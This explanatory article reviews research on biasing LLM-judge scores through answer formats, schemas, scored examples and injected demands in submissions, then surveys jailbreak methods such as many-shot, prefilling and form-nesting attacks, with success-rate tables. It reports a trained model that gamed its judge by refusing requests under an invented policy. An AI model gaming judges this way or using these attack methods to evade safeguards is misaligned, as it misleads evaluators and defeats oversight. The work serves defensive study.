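# How Forced Answer Formats and Response Schemas Can Bias Scores from LLM Judges

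## How a judge model turns a text into a score

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares texts. Its operator supplies the text, some criteria and instructions for the format of the answer, and a small program then turns the model's reply into a number or a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are crude. Those measures mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference text, which is a poor way to grade a story. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the judge model as an attempt to combine an expert's reading with the speed and low cost of automatic measures.

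The instruction about answer format asks the judge model for, say, a digit from 1 to 5 or a short record with named fields, so that the program can find the score. The format can also change the score, and in several known cases it raises it. People other than the operator can sometimes influence the format.

### From essay to stored mark

Suppose a school wants marks from 1 to 5 for essays on whether the town should close its centre to cars. The person running the judge model first writes a judge template, a prompt that stays the same for every pupil. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) builds its templates from an instruction, the criteria, the requested output format and placeholders for the text under judgment. The school's template contains an instruction to grade the essay, a description of what earns a 5 and what earns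 a 1, a request for a few sentences of reasons followed by the mark in double square brackets, and an empty slot for the essay.

A program copies one pupil's essay into the slot. The essay is the submission, and it is the one part of the prompt that the school did not write. Gu and colleagues put the whole process into a formula:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the submission, C is the context (mostly the template), ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over possible replies, and E is the resulting evaluation. The template can place the submission at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and ⊕ stands for any of these arrangements.

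The model generates its reply, perhaps three sentences of reasons followed by a 3 in brackets. A parser, often just a few lines of pattern-matching code, extracts the digit from the brackets and records it in the pupil's row. Anything that later uses the mark, such as a class average, uses only the digit.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used a very similar chain to grade trial exams from Estonia. The official rubric has nine categories worth 0 to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27. They sent each essay to the model nine times, once per category, so that the judgment on spelling could not affect the judgment on argument. Each time, they asked for a short explanation before the score. The method worked tolerably well on these essays, which were honest attempts at the exam. On the ninth-grade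 essays, GPT-4o's totals differed from the average of two human graders by 2.66 points on average, and 67% of its totals fell within the range of the two humans' marks.

The parser deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Gu and colleagues point out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, but a rule written for one wording will miss the other. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 models on four reply formats. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the verdict in brackets when asked, but only a few consistently returned a JSON record (plain text with named fields and values) with nothing around it. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names, so they loosened their parser to avoid excluding the model.

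*AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which describes a system for analysing the security of mobile networks, instead uses a strict parser, allows up to three retries, and then excludes the item. Either policy can change the results. A forgiving parser may extract a digit that was not the verdict, while exclusion is harmless only if failures are equally common among good and bad texts. *AutoSec-RAN* at least avoids the worst practice, which is to assign a default score when parsing fails, since a default of 3 would overrate an essay that deserved a 1.

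### Each token depends on the tokens before it

A language model writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and the step repeats. For a prompt p, the probability of a whole reply t₁ … tₙ is therefore a product:

P(t₁ … tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

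The score is one of these tokens. Suppose that when the model is about to write the score for an essay, it gives a probability of 0.15 to a 2, 0.45 to a 3, 0.30 to a 4 and 0.10 to a 5. If the software always takes the most likely token, the essay gets a 3. If it samples from these probabilities, the essay has a 30% chance of getting a 4. An operator with access to the probabilities can also compute the expected score, the sum of each score times its probability, which here is 3.35. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected score on a scale from 0 to 9 to separate texts that would otherwise tie.

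All these probabilities depend on what already stands in the reply. After two sentences about missing evidence a 2 becomes likelier, and after two sentences of praise a 4 does. If the format puts the digit first, no written reasons exist yet that could affect it, and the reasons that follow continue a text in which the essay already has its mark. (Reasoning models soften this, since they generate working text before the visible reply.)

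Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, used 25 sets of dialogues with known faults to measure how scores change when the judge gives its reasons before or after the score. Their scale ran from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems. One version of GPT-4 gave a mean score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and a more favourable 3.26 when it gave the score first, although its reasons were similar in both cases. The order had little effect on a later version of GPT-4, which gave slightly lower scores when it wrote its reasons first.

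Those models are old now, but a later study found an effect in the same direction. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether an answer met a criterion, and compared critique-then-verdict with verdict-then-critique. Judges who gave the verdict first were more inclined to say yes, so they recognised more of the answers that met the criterion but caught fewer of those that did not. Verdict-first still had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, perhaps because a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Asking for reasons first therefore does not always make a judge more accurate.

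### Instructions and essay arrive as one text

The text that precedes the reply includes the essay. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that software usually builds the model's input by string concatenation, appending the data to the prompt. Chat systems add role tags, which mark whether each stretch of text comes from the operator, the user or the model itself, but the tags are still tokens in the same stream. Some experimental designs, such as the one in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), keep the sources in separate streams, but ordinary models do not.

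Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training data was identical web text inside different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then wrapped a whole conversation about gardening in user tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as the model's reasoning, at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%. Style outweighed the tag in that model, which is worrying for a judge that grades essays, because a pupil controls the style of the essay completely.

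Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that a model was only meant to process. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this method does not carry over to prompts because English, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data. Quotation marks around the essay and warnings in the template are worth having, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) they create no hard security boundary.

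Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, though the two overlap. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Models aren't trained to refuse to write the digit 5, so the problem with an injected 5 is only that the pupil asked for it, not the school. The two overlap in technique. Some jailbreaks imitate a more trusted part of the conversation, for instance with faked earlier answers in which the model has already complied, and Ye and colleagues count these as prompt injections too. Someone who wants a good mark can use the same kind of imitation to influence a judge.

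### Scores, comparisons and enforced formats

In pointwise judging, the model marks one text by itself. In pairwise judging it picks the better of two texts, and in listwise judging it ranks a whole set. *JudgeStealer* (2026) sets out these definitions and also distinguishes prompted judges from reward models, whose criteria are fixed by training and which usually return a number without an explanation. A prompted judge takes its criteria from the template, so the same model can mark both essays and computer code, but its marks can change with the wording of the prompt.

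Pointwise formats differ mainly in how many answers they allow. A binary format offers yes or no. A Likert scale is a short ordered scale, typically 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Other scales run from 0 to 100, as in a prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) that allows only a single integer, with no explanation. The number of steps on a scale affects the scores. Some pairwise formats force a choice, some allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good texts from a tie between two bad ones.

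An operator can request a format in the prompt template or enforce it through constrained decoding. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* warns that even careful prompting can produce broken JSON or leave out required fields. In constrained decoding, the operator supplies a response schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values, and the software blocks every token that would violate it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) draws the same distinction between the company's earlier JSON mode, which made valid JSON more likely but did not enforce a particular schema, and the new feature, which does.

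Benchmark builders like schema enforcement because it removes parsing failures. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that sends every response to five judge models, gives this reason for its schema. It also claims that structured output reduces known biases of judge models, such as the preference for longer answers. That is a much stronger claim, because a schema that permits the digits 1 to 5 guarantees that the judge returns one of those digits, but not that the response deserves that score.

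### Why errors in the text's favour matter

An exam mark that is too low is more likely to come to light than one that is too high, because the pupil it harms has a reason to appeal. Karjus and colleagues report that Estonian pupils lodged 69 appeals against their upper secondary exam marks in 2023 and 96 in 2024, and that more than half succeeded.

Training a language model on a judge's scores amplifies the judge's errors. Zhang and colleagues describe a common recipe in which the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Training then makes high-reward answers more frequent, including those the judge rewarded by mistake. Liu and colleagues observed this in a small model they trained against a judge. It learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment calling its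 refusal appropriate. The model also won around 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that might have exposed the problem but whose default judge, GPT-4.1, had the same weakness.

Peer review is the other place where a generous error can do harm, though how the judge model influences the decision varies. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers at the AAAI-26 conference received a clearly labelled AI review, but these reviews carried no scores or recommendations. Unofficial use is harder to see, but Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that, in a survey after the ICML 2026 conference, 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted to using one. Gal (2026) warns in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New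 Risks to the Scientific Community* that inflated AI reviews could move human editors from rejection towards acceptance.

### Three routes to a biased score

An answer format can bias scores even when nobody is trying to manipulate the judge. The prompt might ask for the score before the reasons, the scale might be one on which the model tends to pick high values, or the parser might fill in a 3 when a score is missing. Because every text is judged in the same format, the ranking may stay the same while the scores shift, but the shift matters when someone compares the scores with a fixed pass mark.

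Someone other than the operator can also bias scores by supplying or editing the response schema. OpenAI calls its schemas "developer-supplied", but the developer and the operator may be different people. A grading service might accept a schema from a customer or load one from a shared library. If an edited schema permits only 4 and 5, no essay can fail, and the change isn't visible in the essay or the template.

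The last way to influence the score is through the submission, which can contain a demand for a particular answer or an imitation of a completed one. Karjus and colleagues added one sentence demanding top marks to each of 100 ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 grade them again. Total scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points and one gained 16, even though the prompt template enclosed the essay in triple quotation marks. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that authors have hidden similar instructions to AI reviewers in published papers, one of which the publisher has since retracted.

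Some ways of manipulating judges use none of these routes. Gal raised AI reviewers' ratings just by having a model rephrase the abstract. The rephrased abstract contained no instructions and did not imitate a finished review. This method exploits the judge's tendency to rate some writing styles higher, and it isn't clear that changing the answer format would help.

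## Few-shot jailbreaks and scored examples in a judge's prompt

A submission that imitates graded examples relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The model continues the pattern in the prompt without any change to its parameters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits GPT-3 with the first demonstration of in-context learning.

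A few-shot prompt gives the model example pairs of inputs and outputs, then a new input to answer. Suppose the school's template includes three of last year's essays, each followed by two sentences of reasons and a mark in double square brackets. The model will probably answer the new essay in the same form, even if the template never describes that form. It may also pick up how generous the marking was, so if all three essays got a 5, the new essay is more likely to get a 5 too.

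The examples don't have to be labelled correctly for this to work. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) summarises 2022 research which found that models rely more on the set of possible labels and the kind of input than on whether each label is correct. If judges behave the same way, an example essay with an undeserved 5 could influence them about as much as one that deserved its 5.

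### How examples became a jailbreak

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the "in-context attack", a jailbreak that uses in-context learning. The attacker puts examples of harmful questions with compliant answers ahead of the question they want answered. The examples can be about other topics. Without examples, the small open model Vicuna-7B complied with 1% of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of about 500. It complied with 8% after one example and 87% after ten. GPT-4 still complied with only 1% after five examples, but with 46% after ten and 81% after twenty.

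Wei and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of answering:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Safety training makes λ, the weight of the harmful part, very small. But a compliant example is likelier under P_H than under P_S by a factor of more than e^Δ, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of P_H by at least that much. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of P_H's, it is enough to have

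k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

examples. With Δ = 1, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that makes 13. If further training makes λ a thousand times smaller, seven more examples cancel the improvement. The proof assumes that examples only shift the balance between two fixed ways of answering, which is surely too simple for a real model, but it does suggest why safety training has trouble keeping up.

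During 2023 the amount of text that a model could take in at once grew from a long essay to several novels. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2024, used the extra room for up to 256 examples. Five had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 were enough for each of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The effect followed a power law in the number of examples n:

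−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side shrinks as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets its starting level, α controls how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is its floor. With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives a left side of 8, or a probability of about 0.03%. Sixteen examples give 2, or about 14%, and 64 give 1, or about 37%.

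Additional safety training raised the curve's starting level but hardly changed its slope, α, so a longer prompt could still jailbreak the model. Changing the labels on the speakers' turns moved the curve without changing its slope, which means the examples didn't have to copy the model's usual conversation format. Performance on harmless tasks also followed power laws, so Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), calls the jailbreak a special case of in-context learning. Developers can't easily train away the mechanism without losing in-context learning that users want.

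Most open models of the time couldn't hold hundreds of examples, so Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, tried to make a few examples more effective. Plain examples had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers added the markers that the model's chat template puts between the user's turn and the model's, and used a program to search a pool for the most effective examples. Eight examples with markers succeeded on 38% of 50 harmful requests, and on 96% when the program chose the examples. On GPT-4, the two techniques together raised the success rate of two examples from 44% to 86%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the markers prompt the model to start answering. The same cue also matters for submissions with counterfeit template sections.

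### Results on newer models

Later studies disagree about how much the number of examples matters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, but *PANDAS* (2025), which also tested models of about that size, found no consistent gain from adding examples. *PANDAS* suggests that small models may retain too little of a long prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) varied the number of examples within prompts of equal length and found that length mattered more, and that attack success rose sharply near 131,000 tokens.

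The leading models have become harder to jailbreak with few-shot examples. Polyakov and Kuznetsov found that plain question-and-answer examples never worked on GPT-5.4, but a reframed version of the same examples sometimes did. They used only a handful of examples, so hundreds might work more often.

Judges may not benefit from this progress, because safety training doesn't discourage models from giving a score of 5. In Wei and colleagues' model, generous marking starts with a much larger λ than bomb-making instructions do, so it should take fewer examples to elicit. But a judge's prompt also contains a rubric and an essay, and both can counteract the examples' effect on the score. Only experiments on judges can show which effect is stronger.

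### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment on the operator's own part of the prompt. The experiment grew out of an accidental finding. The researchers were using a judge model to score a financial advice assistant, and when they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted.

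They then tested five judges on four benchmarks with 5,421 responses in total, changing the prompt but not the responses being judged. The baseline prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and had no reference answer. The variants listed the scores from 5 to 1 or in random order, replaced the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled with its score. They set the sampling temperature to 0 to remove most random variation.

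The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of responses whose score differed from the baseline, on the largest benchmark, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses).

| Judge | Scores listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
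| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Even replacing numerals with letters changed about a fifth of GPT-4o's scores. Most changes were small, and scores moved by an average of 0.21 points with letters and 0.56 with the reference answer. The comparison doesn't include a second run of the baseline prompt, so some of the lower flip rates may be ordinary variation between runs, which a temperature of 0 doesn't always eliminate.

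A flip also isn't necessarily an error. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench from 0.567 to 0.584, and listing them in random order raised it to 0.595, more than any other change to order or labels. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random order because they think it makes the rubric less coherent, and it lowered the correlation for most of the other judges.

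Reference answers had the largest effect on the distribution of scores. To test references below 5, the team had one of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write answers that fitted the rubric's descriptions of scores 1 to 4, and the other check them. With these references, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the new response a score similar to the reference's. A reference scored 5 changed many scores but did not pull them towards 5. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend using one because it brought scores closest to the human ones, plausibly because a perfect answer to the same question shows the judge what the response lacks.

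This is good evidence that a scored reference can shift a judge's scores even without an attacker. It doesn't show whether the number or the text caused the shift, because an answer labelled 2 was also written to deserve a 2. The exception matters for score inflation because someone trying to inflate a score would choose the label 5.

Operators sometimes add scored examples on purpose. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) gave judges one scored example from a different question before the judges rated four candidate answers from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 picked the best answer 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. The benefit disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight ratings per answer. But they measured only whether the best answer got the highest score, so their result would usually stay the same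 if an example raised all four scores by a point.

### An earlier score with no example attached

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, came closer to isolating the effect of the number. They gave eight judges the same 20 texts, all of moderate to good quality, to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, they also told the judges in the prompt that the text was a revision, and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the acceptance threshold.

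Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the extra information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's results hardly changed. Neither warning the judges to disregard the information nor asking them to reason step by step reduced the effect on scores.

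In a few cases examined more closely, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its exact value. The judges may therefore have treated the text as one that had already failed, and are unlikely to have averaged their own scores with the earlier ones. Since every earlier score was below the threshold, the experiment shows only that a record of failing scores lowers new ones. A fake record of top marks might raise scores by as much, or it might raise them by much less because a text that already deserves a 4 has little room to rise.

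### Fake gradings inside a submission

None of these experiments puts the examples inside the essay, where a pupil could put them. An operator's reference answer is in the prompt template, where the judge can reasonably rely on it, while a pupil's fake examples would be part of the text being graded. A judge that distinguishes the template from the essay could be influenced by the reference answer but not by the fake examples.

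Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, adapted many-shot jailbreaking to automatic grading. They collected 100 real student responses to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Before each response, they placed the same 32 invented gradings, each with a question, an answer, full marks and a justification. One invented answer was blank but still got full marks, with a justification that praised technical details the answer didn't contain. The real reference answer and rubric came after the student's response.

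For comparison, they also tried short written demands for full marks and demands that another model had refined by trial and error. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score at all. The average success rate across the three attacks, five graders and four sets of questions was 56.9%, and the fake gradings were the most effective overall. The next table shows the results when the template also contained a warning against manipulation. Its last column gives the average score gain as a share of the scale.

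| Grader | Scores raised by written demands | Scores raised by fake gradings | Average gain from fake gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 56% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 40% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 84% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost completely ignored the written demands, but the fake gradings raised two in five of its scores. Random variation can't explain much of that, because it would also have raised more than 3% of the scores when the submission contained a written demand. The fake gradings contain no command, so they may still influence a model that has learned to ignore commands in a submission. Plain demands swayed Llama-3.1-8B more easily than fake gradings did.

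The warnings also did less here than in the jailbreak experiments. Anil and colleagues cut the success rate of a 205-example prompt from 61% to 2% by putting warnings before and after it, whereas putting examples of refusals before it only cut the rate to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes putting a single refusal after the attacker's examples instead. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but a warning against harmful answers can draw on a model's safety training, which a warning to a grader can't.

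Fake graded examples in a submission can raise a judge's score, but the reason is uncertain. Li, Filippov and colleagues didn't test 32 honest gradings with a mixture of marks, or neutral text of the same length. The full marks may have led the grader to give higher scores, as in-context learning would predict. But the long insertion may also have drawn attention away from the rubric, or the grader may have counted the content of the invented justifications as part of the student's answer. Testing fake gradings with low marks would help separate these explanations, because scores should fall if the grader learns from the marks.

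## Jailbreaks that dictate the form of the answer

Fake gradings work by example, while other jailbreaks state what form the answer must take, such as the words it must begin with or the blanks it must fill. These demands look harmless because people often ask for particular formats. Most refusals open with an apology or the words "I cannot" and continue in full sentences, so a format that excludes these features makes a refusal less likely. Whether the same method can suppress a low mark depends on how much a low mark resembles a refusal.

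### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation for why jailbreaks work, called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

Suppose a prompt asks the model to begin with an eager agreement and then answer a harmful question. The instruction about the opening is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. A refusal hardly ever follows an eager agreement in the model's training text, so the most likely continuation is the harmful answer. A related attack bans apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot", which makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely. Once the model has started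 to answer, it seldom switches to refusing.

The researchers tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. They labelled every answer by hand. A program that searches for apologies would have counted any answer without one as a successful jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

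| Demand added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Begin with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Begin with an eager agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Consider apologising and adding disclaimers | 0% | 0% |
| Avoid apologies, disclaimers and typical refusal words | 25% | 16% |
| Use only short words and no punctuation | 22% | 25% |
| Answer only in JSON, as a list of four-word strings | 34% | 9% |
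| Continue a JSON dataset of harmful requests and answers | 53% | 0% |

The greeting and the reversed rules are the important controls, because they show that an added demand has little effect unless it makes a refusal awkward. However, the test used only 32 requests, and on GPT-4 the greeting got two answers while the eager agreement got seven.

The JSON results have a second possible explanation, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so a model may be able to write JSON without having learned to refuse in it. The dataset attack also includes worked examples, which can jailbreak a model on their own. Combining several demands about form with an encoded request worked far better than any single demand. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81%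 with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) follows up on mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

The competing-objectives explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt could test it only from outside, without access to the models' training, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. The explanation implies that making models larger won't solve the problem, because the conflict can be part of the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, rewarded the model for staying close to the original text predictor even while it learned to behave safely.

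### Prefilling and shallow safety training

A model can ignore a request to begin its answer with certain words. Prefilling prevents this because the person running the model writes those words and the model has to continue from them.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that these jailbreaks are so effective because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, it began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then compared the probabilities that this model and its base version, which had no safety training, assigned to each token of harmful answers to the same instructions. The two models differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

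In the reverse experiment, the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% of the instructions to 2.1%. The model had never had any safety training, but it had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows where the weakness lies. With h₁ for the first token and h₂… for all the later ones, it is

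P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂… | x, h₁)

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If the two factors were, for example, 0.001 and 0.9, the model would give the harmful answer 0.09% of the time, which looks safe. But if someone prefills h₁, the first factor no longer applies, and the probability rises to 90%.

Ordinary training does little about the second factor. People who write example answers don't begin with instructions for a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. If it always opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it has little chance to learn to stop there.

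To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues started the model's responses with the opening tokens of real harmful answers. Five tokens produced a success rate of 42.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%. They then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The success rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a small loss in general usefulness. Shallow safety training therefore results from how developers usually train models, which they can change. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and proposes that a model write an explicit assessment and a decision before it answers.

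*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the largest test of prefilling, with 23 types of opening tried on 50 open-weight models using 179 harmful requests. On nearly all of the leading models, at least one opening worked for almost every request. This measure favors the attacker, who had 115 attempts per request because each type of opening came in five versions.

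Success rates varied widely by opening. Across six recent models, a general agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, compared with 47.1% for an agreement that named the request and 73.7% for an opening that imitated an internal system message. Newer models can often still refuse after a simple yes, so the first few tokens matter less than they did in Llama 2, but refusal is less likely after an opening that gives a reason to continue.

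A forced opening can also do damage by making a reasoning model skip its reasoning. Attacks on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 25% of requests when the opening was placed in its reasoning, and on at least 99% when the prefilled text skipped the reasoning and began the final answer. The model's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 96.2%, and skipping the reasoning lowered it by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost all of the openings. Two Qwen models that kept their reasoning lost little or no accuracy with most openings. Grading essays differs from solving maths problems, but an operator who makes a judge return a bare digit should check whether the format also cuts off its reasoning.

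Only someone who controls the call to the model can prefill its answer. A pupil can't do this, but can write an essay that asks the model to open its answer in a particular way. Some providers have withdrawn prefilling even from operators. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) notes that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that this model also rejects forced tool use, a setting that makes a model reply by calling a function. It directs developers who need JSON in a fixed schema to structured outputs or strict tool use instead. Older judge code that prefills the start of the JSON record will therefore fail on these models. An attacker who writes an enforced schema can also use it to block a refusal.

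### Harmful requests recast as forms

An attacker can also hide a harmful request inside a seemingly unrelated task. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, call this scenario nesting. The prompt asks the model to complete an unfinished program, table or story whose missing parts are the harmful content. Models have seen many such tasks in training, and completing them is normally useful. The researchers combined nesting with changes in wording, such as misspelling sensitive words.

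*The Trojan Example* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a template that looks like a request for a safety analysis. One blank is for an example of the dangerous text, and a later one is for a critique of that example. A model that would refuse a direct request for the text may write it as material for the critique.

Both teams tested the form and the disguised wording separately. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for selected models. In Ding and colleagues' results, "form only" means code completion, and "wording only" means the better of two single changes to the wording.

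| Study | Model | Wording only | Form only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 95.4 | 86.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.0 | 14.8 | 58.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | Claude 2 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 69.6 |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 62.8 |
| Liu, Long and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 | 47 | 97 |
| Liu, Long and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 88 | 100 |
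| Liu, Long and colleagues | DeepSeek-3.1 | 7 | 38 | 100 |
| Liu, Long and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 58 | 5 | 77 |

The required form accounted for most of the attacks' success on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Llama 3 8B, probably because Llama reacted to the harmful words themselves, which the template didn't hide. The full attacks could also revise a prompt that failed, so the last column isn't the success rate of a single attempt. Even so, Liu, Long and colleagues succeeded on the first attempt more than 70% of the time with most models.

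Ding and colleagues suggest that the outer task draws the model's attention away from the harmful part. They estimated which words influenced the model most and found that these shifted from words like "steal" to words like "table" and "enhance", though they show this for only a few prompts. Their defence experiment is better evidence. When an added instruction told GPT-4 to be useful, the attacks succeeded 74.7% of the time. An instruction to be both safe and useful reduced this to 48.4%, and an instruction to put safety first reduced it to 4.9%. Competing objectives would predict this result, since the model could evidently detect the danger once the instruction said which aim came first. With GPT-3.5, putting safety first still left a success rate of 82.1%, which fell to 3.3% when the instruction also reminded the model to scrutinise the request.

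Training a model to resist one form of jailbreak protected it unevenly against others. After Ding and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to resist harmful code completion, the success rate of table filling fell from 100% to 0%, but story continuation still worked 88.1% of the time.

They also asked GPT-4 to classify the finished attack prompts, and it flagged about nine in ten as harmful. Yet it had answered more than half of such prompts when asked to complete them. Recognising harmful text and declining to write it are evidently separate behaviours. The template in *The Trojan Example* depends on this gap. Without the request for a critique, the template's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 97% to 68%.

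### Bad Likert Judge

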